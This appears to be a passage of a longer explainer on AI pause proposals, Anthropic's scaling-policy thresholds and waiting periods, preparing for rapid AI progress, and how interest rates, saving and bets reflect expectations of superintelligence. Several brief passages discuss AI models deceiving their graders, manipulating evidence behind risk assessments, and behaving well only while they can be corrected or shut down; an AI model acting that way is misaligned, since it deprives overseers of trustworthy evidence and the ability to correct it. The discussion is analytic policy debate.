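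A pause would delay whatever good a superintelligence could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. By the method Gowers used, cutting the probability of extinction by just under 0.4 percentage points would save as many lives. That death toll is also too high, because new drugs would still need trials. Lost benefits are therefore a strong objection only for someone who thinks a year's delay would barely change the risk, or who expects the delay to last far longer.

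In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), the LessWrong user wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" and might mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, had already called this worry "kind of crazy" in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She compares it to a person on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again.

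wolajacy is probably right about the short run. Anthropic alone had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power by late October, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it would struggle to pay for that if its models stopped improving. But wolajacy accepts that chips would keep getting better during a winter, which would make each later attempt cheaper. For the loss to be permanent, every later generation would have to decline to try.

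### Rivals, inspectors and competition law

Amodei now supports slowing down but opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about how long safety work will take. The United States may be able to use its lead for a year or two of careful work, but no lead is long enough for a decade of it.

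Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. The world does not yet have the necessary tools, so *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of AI companies have signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. One advantage of this cap is that inspectors can find a large data centre and count its chips. Christiano's pause on algorithms would be quicker to start but much harder to check, since a better algorithm may be a few pages of code. Inspections thorough enough to find that code would also create a risk that inspectors leak it.

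Companies that slow down together may break competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, and that Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because companies could slow down without making an agreement with each other.

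It would also partly answer Karpf (2026), who argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leading company can gain from a rule that preserves everyone's position. That is a reason to have someone else write the rule, but it doesn't make the rule a bad idea.

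### What Anthropic has promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then replaced this policy with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the US government had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. For example, according to a RAND report, security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

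Some of Anthropic's promises still apply whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists among them protections against chemical and biological weapons, and a commitment to pursue published safety goals once AI research is automated. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

The threshold for automated research is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company can cross it in either of two ways:

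- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- It observes or expects "dramatic acceleration", meaning that progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI gave such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

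For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year, and at double that rate it would grow 81-fold (9²) a year.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 6 November, after reading METR's report, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research. Zinner (2026), who compares the filings in *Derived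 from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement that the threshold had been met. The forecasts behind the decision are not public, so outsiders cannot check it.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down, but it does commit the company to ambitious security research, to logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for threats, and to publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. One of the goals was to automate the search for ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, and to do it at least as well as outside testers working for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date for this goal as 6 October.

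The policy does require a delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close rivals have made such a case, it must delay until it matches them. Neither rule covers a close race with a rival whose safety is unclear, where Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This case is the most dangerous and now the most likely. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival is close.

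### Waiting periods

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones, assuming companies applied them throughout takeoff.

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
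|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges. A simple calculation shows why the delays are short. While it waits, a company still does research with its older model. If the new model would make research *m* times as fast as the old one does, the time lost is

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1/*m*).

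A 75-day wait before using a new model delays progress by 37.5 days if the model doubles the pace of research, and by 67.5 days if it makes research ten times as fast. A single wait can never delay progress by more than its own length. The total delay depends on how many new models a company has to wait for, so the later milestone is delayed more.

Amodei also announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thought the estimate was slightly too low. These measures let companies practise slowing down, but they would not provide the extra years that the AI Futures Project thinks are needed for safety.

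On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Axios did not report how many employees held these views. The number of people who signed the statement on pacing is known, but the statement calls only for the option to slow down, so that number does not show how many want to use it.

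Staff also debated keeping future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would not stop an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a company. Anthropic similarly replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Problems that arrive before a helpful superintelligence

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that people should prepare for much more than the danger of misaligned AI. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and illustrate the pace by imagining the last century sped up tenfold. In that version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real crisis that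 if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "filled with far more risks".

Technology would speed up in this way, but people would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the same century while awake for only 100 minutes a day.

Their estimate is based on the AI workforce growing 25-fold a year, from 2.5 times as many chips and a tenfold gain in efficiency. With Tadepalli's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, the workforce would grow about sixfold a year. That is still far faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year, though experiments and trials would slow progress in many fields.

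An aligned superintelligence could solve many of the resulting problems, but people can't leave a problem for it if the problem will arise, or the chance to solve it will pass, before the superintelligence exists. The table applies these two tests to some of the challenges and preparations that Forethought lists.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered bioweapons | No | An AI far short of superintelligence could help someone make one |
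| Agreeing to share power | No | Whoever pulls ahead has less reason to agree |
| Spreading data centres across democratic countries | No | Construction takes years |
| Letting governments use advanced AI | No | Officials need the tools during the crisis, and procurement rules change slowly |
| Property claims in space | Partly | Someone must settle the principle before the first claims, but not the details |
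| Rights of digital minds | Partly | Companies may come to depend on having no rules, but the science is unsettled |

Agreements to share power are the clearest example of an opportunity that disappears early. Two countries that each think they have an even chance of winning may both prefer a guaranteed half to a gamble on getting everything. Once one of them has a 95% chance, an equal split would require it to give up nearly half of what it expects. The best time for such an agreement is therefore when forecasters know least about who will win, but that is also when governments are hardest to convince that they need one.

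Most of these preparations are useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2045, which makes them easier to defend than a pause. But they would help less with the earlier date, because legislatures and builders could finish few of them in time.

### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

Leaving a problem to a later machine makes sense if the machine arrives before the damage is done, people can still act on its advice, and those who control it want the problem solved. For example, nobody needs to design a tax system for the asteroid belt this year, and work on it now would be wasted if a superintelligence could do it better and much faster.

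Leaving problems to a superintelligence assumes that it is aligned and that people can tell. That assumption is circular when the problem is alignment itself. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Patel summarises the hope as being that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

Several weak methods used together could still have a good chance of success. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. That would be sufficient if any one method was enough. But the failures are probably related, because a model that has learned to deceive its graders could defeat several methods at once. Developers would also need to know which method had worked.

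One way around the circle is to use weaker AIs, which people can still check, to help align slightly stronger ones, and so on. Each step requires evidence that the last one succeeded. In its safety policy, Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence, so it recommends very high standards of proof. Meeting those standards takes time, so relying on AI to solve alignment strengthens the case for slowing down.

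In the debate hosted by Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well far more numerous and capable AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Current behaviour is some evidence of how later AIs would act, but people can still correct or switch off today's systems, which would give even an AI with bad goals a reason to behave well.

### Planning for more than one date

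Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. He thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. He has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, so in his view any plan that doesn't need more time than 2027 allows has to include slowing down.

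An invented example shows how hard it is to pass both. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2028, 2033 or 2040. The first column of probabilities roughly follows Kokotajlo's view, and the second Erdil's. An emergency plan puts everything into measures that work within a year, such as a pause and better security. A slow plan puts treaties, inspectors and institutions in place. The values run from 0, for a catastrophe, to 100.

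| Arrival | Probability, early view | Probability, late view | Value of emergency plan | Value of slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 55% | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| 2033 | 30% | 30% | 30 | 60 |
| 2040 | 15% | 50% | 25 | 80 |

On the early view, the emergency plan is worth 40.25 (0.55 × 50 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.15 × 25) and the slow plan is worth 35.5. On the late view, the emergency plan is worth 31.5 and the slow plan is worth 60.

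The emergency plan has another drawback. Its supporters have to persuade people that superintelligence is likely to arrive in 2028, and if the year passes without it, officials may ignore the next warning. Suppose this lowers the plan's value by 15 points whenever superintelligence arrives later. On the early view, the chance of a later arrival is 45%, so the plan's expected value falls by 6.75 points to 33.5. The slow plan is then the better choice, even for someone who thinks 2028 is more likely than not.

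Dividing the effort between the two plans may do better than either alone. If a mixed plan were worth 40, 50 and 60 at the three dates, its expected value would be 46 on the early view and 53 on the late one. It would gain 10.5 points over the slow plan if the early view is right and lose 7 if the late view is right. These figures assume that half the effort achieves more than half the result. That assumption is reasonable for security and inspection tools, which would help at any date, but less reasonable for a pause, because a partial pause may only let a rival catch up.

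RAND has proposed a similar mixture for the United States, called "Freedom of Action". According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the strategy is to spend money now on keeping options open, for example by building technology to verify agreements and preparing "break-glass" plans for a crisis. In the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, one objection to acting sooner was that if a pause begins now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". Support might then collapse before the pause had achieved much.

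This loss of credibility has already happened. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the dates in *AI 2027* later, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as "backpedaling", although 2027 had not yet begun. In November 2025 they had added a note to the scenario explaining the year in its title, but few people who read a title look for such a note. When most of the same people returned to 2027 a year later, they had to persuade an audience that had read about their backpedaling.

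Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing probabilities, and governments can avoid some of it by tying their plans to events instead of years. A law could stop companies from using new models for AI research if outside evaluators found that progress had reached three times its old rate. Nobody would have to guess when that will happen, and the law would do little harm if it took until 2035. But Anthropic found that its own thresholds were much more ambiguous when it got close to them than they had seemed earlier, so the law would also have to name who decides and give them access to the evidence that METR could not publish.

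## Saving, investing and betting before an expected transition

Anyone with a salary already has to choose how much of it to save, even if governments put off decisions about superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and thinks "all bets are off" afterwards, has an unusual reason to spend the money now. If enough investors thought this way, interest rates would rise, so market prices may indicate whether investors believe the claim.

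### Why abundance and extinction would both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect either very fast growth or extinction. Someone who will soon be ten times richer gains little from extra savings, and someone who will soon be dead gains nothing. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the standard model,

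real interest rate = impatience + (curvature of utility × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction,

or *r* = *ρ* + *σg* + *δ*. Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in the impatience term, but a separate term makes its effect easier to see. The table assumes impatience of 1% and curvature of 1.

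| Expected growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% |

Adding the terms works as an approximation when the risk is small. For a large risk, Chow and colleagues, in an earlier essay, describe someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will die out within a year. If this person borrows $10 at zero interest, their expected repayment is $5, because half the time nobody will be left to collect. Borrowing is attractive at any interest rate below 100%.

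The essay also allows for uncertainty about when "transformative AI" will arrive. In its main model, this AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises economic growth to 30% a year. The next table shows how much various forecasts, made at the end of 2022, would raise the 30-year real interest rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
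| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13 points |

Changing the 15% chance of extinction to 0% or 100% has little effect on the rate, moving it only from 5.8% to 6.3% in the 45% case. A very high rate would therefore suggest that investors expected something extreme, but it wouldn't show whether they expected it to be good or bad.

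The evidence linking real interest rates to growth is moderately good. High real rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, though the data cover only a few decades. There is almost no direct evidence for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on how individuals respond when they expect a shorter life. For example, people who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

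### Real rates in 2026

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026 (Halperin, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center, 2026). By August it was around 3%, near an 18-year high (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

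These rates are about what the formula gives for 2% growth and no extinction risk. But the model tends to overestimate rates, so the change since 2022 is more informative than the level. If AI caused the whole 1.4-point rise, the model would imply a roughly one in four chance of transformative AI within about twenty years. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 higher than that. Halperin said in March that rates looked nothing like what they would be if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco.

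AI probably did not cause the whole rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. They attribute about a fifth of the rise to news about government deficits and call the rest a puzzle.

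Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls mostly followed releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. Investors do seem to take AI seriously, but rates fell after good news about its progress, whereas Chow and colleagues predict a rise. In the simplest economic model, that means investors came to expect slower growth, or a lower chance of extinction or limitless abundance. Neither is an obvious response to a better AI model, which suggests the economic model is missing something.

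AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting superintelligence. Robertson reports that large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about double the total for 2025, while governments were also borrowing heavily. Lenders want higher returns to buy so many bonds. Investors may also expect an AI productivity boom, as a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggests in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026).

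### Who sets the price of a bond

Interest rates reflect beliefs about AI only if bond traders have such beliefs. A commenter on the essay by Chow and colleagues doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. Another pointed out that many employees at the trading firm Jane Street know the arguments about AI, but the firm doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off. Chow and colleagues reply that if rates are three percentage points too low, a correction would move the value of US government debt by at least $1 trillion, which gives traders a strong incentive to think about the question.

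The doubt was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now. In February 2026, share prices fell after an essay by Citrini described AI destroying white-collar jobs, though it is disputed whether the essay caused the fall. But an investor who has heard of superintelligence may still not have worked out what it implies for a 30-year bond.

Unequal gains are a more serious problem for the argument. The growth term in the formula should be the rate at which bond buyers expect their own consumption to grow. Suppose the economy grows by 11% a year, but bond buyers expect to lose their jobs and consume 1% less each year. With impatience of 1% and curvature of 1, the real rate is 1% − 1%, or zero. A Blockworks newsletter describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the risk-free rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

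Chow and colleagues argue that rich investors have more influence on asset prices, so interest rates would rise even if only a minority became extremely wealthy. That would be true if the same minority decided how much to lend to the government. If that minority mostly holds shares in AI companies while worried workers buy government bonds, rates could fall. Greater uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

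Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth makes savings less useful when it brings more of the same goods, but may not when it brings new ones. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2035 has a good reason to save for it, because no amount of money can buy it today.

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors in general don't expect everyone to become rich or die within a few years. They are much weaker evidence against a superintelligence that enriches its owners and leaves most people worse off.

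### Stop saving, or buy shares?

Saving for retirement is still worthwhile if outcomes between extinction and abundance are likely enough. Some people see no point in it because they take "all bets are off" to mean one of those extremes, and savings would be useless after extinction and unnecessary in abundance. Suppose a 40-year-old invests $1,000 at 3% above inflation instead of spending it now. It would double in real value in about 24 years and be useful if neither extreme had happened.

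| Outcome | Probability | Value of a dollar in retirement, relative to one today |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 |
| Abundance for everyone | 40% | 0.1 |
| Life much as it is now | 30% | 1 |
| AI takes most jobs and its owners share little | 10% | 3 |

On average, a dollar in retirement is worth 0.64 of a dollar today. Each dollar saved becomes two, worth 1.28, so saving is better than spending, even though the saver sees a 60% chance that the money will be worth little or nothing. This result depends on the last outcome, which the saver thinks is unlikely. If that outcome were impossible and its 10% went to abundance, each dollar saved would be worth only 0.70, and spending would be better.

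OpenAI has warned its investors that it may be difficult to know what role money will play after AGI. This is a limited form of the claim that nobody can predict the future. It also raises the possibility that agreements will lapse, since a share's value depends on the law that enforces it. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that saving is pointless, because people who don't know whether they will need money usually keep some. OpenAI's investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025, so presumably most of them expect to be able to spend their returns.

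The opposite advice is to own as much capital as possible, because wages may fall when AI can do most work. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households racing to build up wealth before AI replaces their labour, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. The same economist also produced the model with rates near zero, so the effect on rates depends heavily on the details. In both models, people have a reason to own a share of AI.

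*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) treats AI shares as insurance. AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface, which warns of errors in one of the later results. In the main example, a "singularity" raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends rise 3.2-fold at AI companies and 1.2-fold at other companies. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares should cost roughly twice as much as others relative to their dividends.

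AI shares are only partial insurance, because founders and early investors keep much of the equity and the companies that gain most may not exist yet. Buyers may also have to pay so much for the shares that they lose money if no singularity happens. The advice to own capital assumes that wages will stop following past trends but that agreements will still be honored. If a superintelligence or its owner can ignore property rights, AI shares offer no more protection than a pension.

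### Betting on the end of the world

"All bets are off" is literally true of an ordinary bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. Caplan writes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

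This is a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Doubling money over 13 years takes a real return of 5.5% a year, so Caplan regards it mainly as a bet that real rates will stay below that. If *r* is the real rate available elsewhere and *n* the number of years, the bet is financially fair when

chance of extinction = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*n* / 2.

At a real rate of 3%, this gives a fair probability of 27% for the 2017 bet. A pessimist who cared only about the money would accept if they thought the chance was higher than that. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan describes paying Greg Colbourn $250 on similar terms, with $500 due in 2030. With less than four years to go, the fair probability for this bet is about 44%.

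These figures are only limits on what each side believes. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, also paid in advance, that runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and would be about 90% likely to cause doom, while the other side put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. Their beliefs were so far apart that almost any terms would have suited both. People may also bet for reasons other than money. For example, Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's excellent betting record to save the world.

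Paying in advance creates a different problem, since the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay years later. Collateral would solve it, but the pessimist made the bet to have money to spend before the world ends, and can't spend what is held as collateral. This limits how large such bets can be.

The winner of a bet on abundance can collect afterwards, but may hardly need the money. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. If a dollar were worth the same to Karnofsky in every outcome, he would need only a one-in-six chance of winning to break even.

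If Karnofsky can win only through abundance, and a dollar's value falls in proportion to how rich people are, the $5,000 would be worth as much in a world four times as rich as $1,250 is today. With ordinary growth of 3% a year, the world would be 1.8 times as rich by 2044, so the $1,000 would be worth about $550. Karnofsky would then need a 31% chance of winning to break even. A catastrophe that halved output would make the winnings more valuable, provided Caplan could still pay.

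People who expect extinction and people who expect abundance therefore both have a reason to take money now in exchange for money later. Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively, and thinks they should be if they believe what they say. His criticism is unfair to someone whose bank charges far more interest than the government pays, or who would be ruined by debt if the world survived. Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing to fund work on AI safety, which could be worthwhile even for someone who doesn't want to spend more on themselves.

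They also suggest betting that rates will rise, by selling borrowed government bonds and buying them back after the price falls. Christiano has written that he has made such a bet on 30-year bonds. A bond fund that loses 20% of its price for each one-point rise in rates would have fallen by roughly a quarter between the end of 2022 and August 2026. The seller would have gained from this, less costs, but rates could have risen for reasons other than AI. The trade also works only if other investors change their minds about AI while money still matters.

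Andrews and Farboodi explain why even a perfect market could not price extinction directly. Investors place no value on payments that arrive after everyone is dead, or when everyone already has everything they want. A contract that pays $1 in 2040 only if humanity has survived would therefore sell for the same price as one that pays $1 in 2040 regardless, whether investors put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. Both contracts would get cheaper relative to cash today if extinction became more likely, but also if investors expected to be very rich by 2040.
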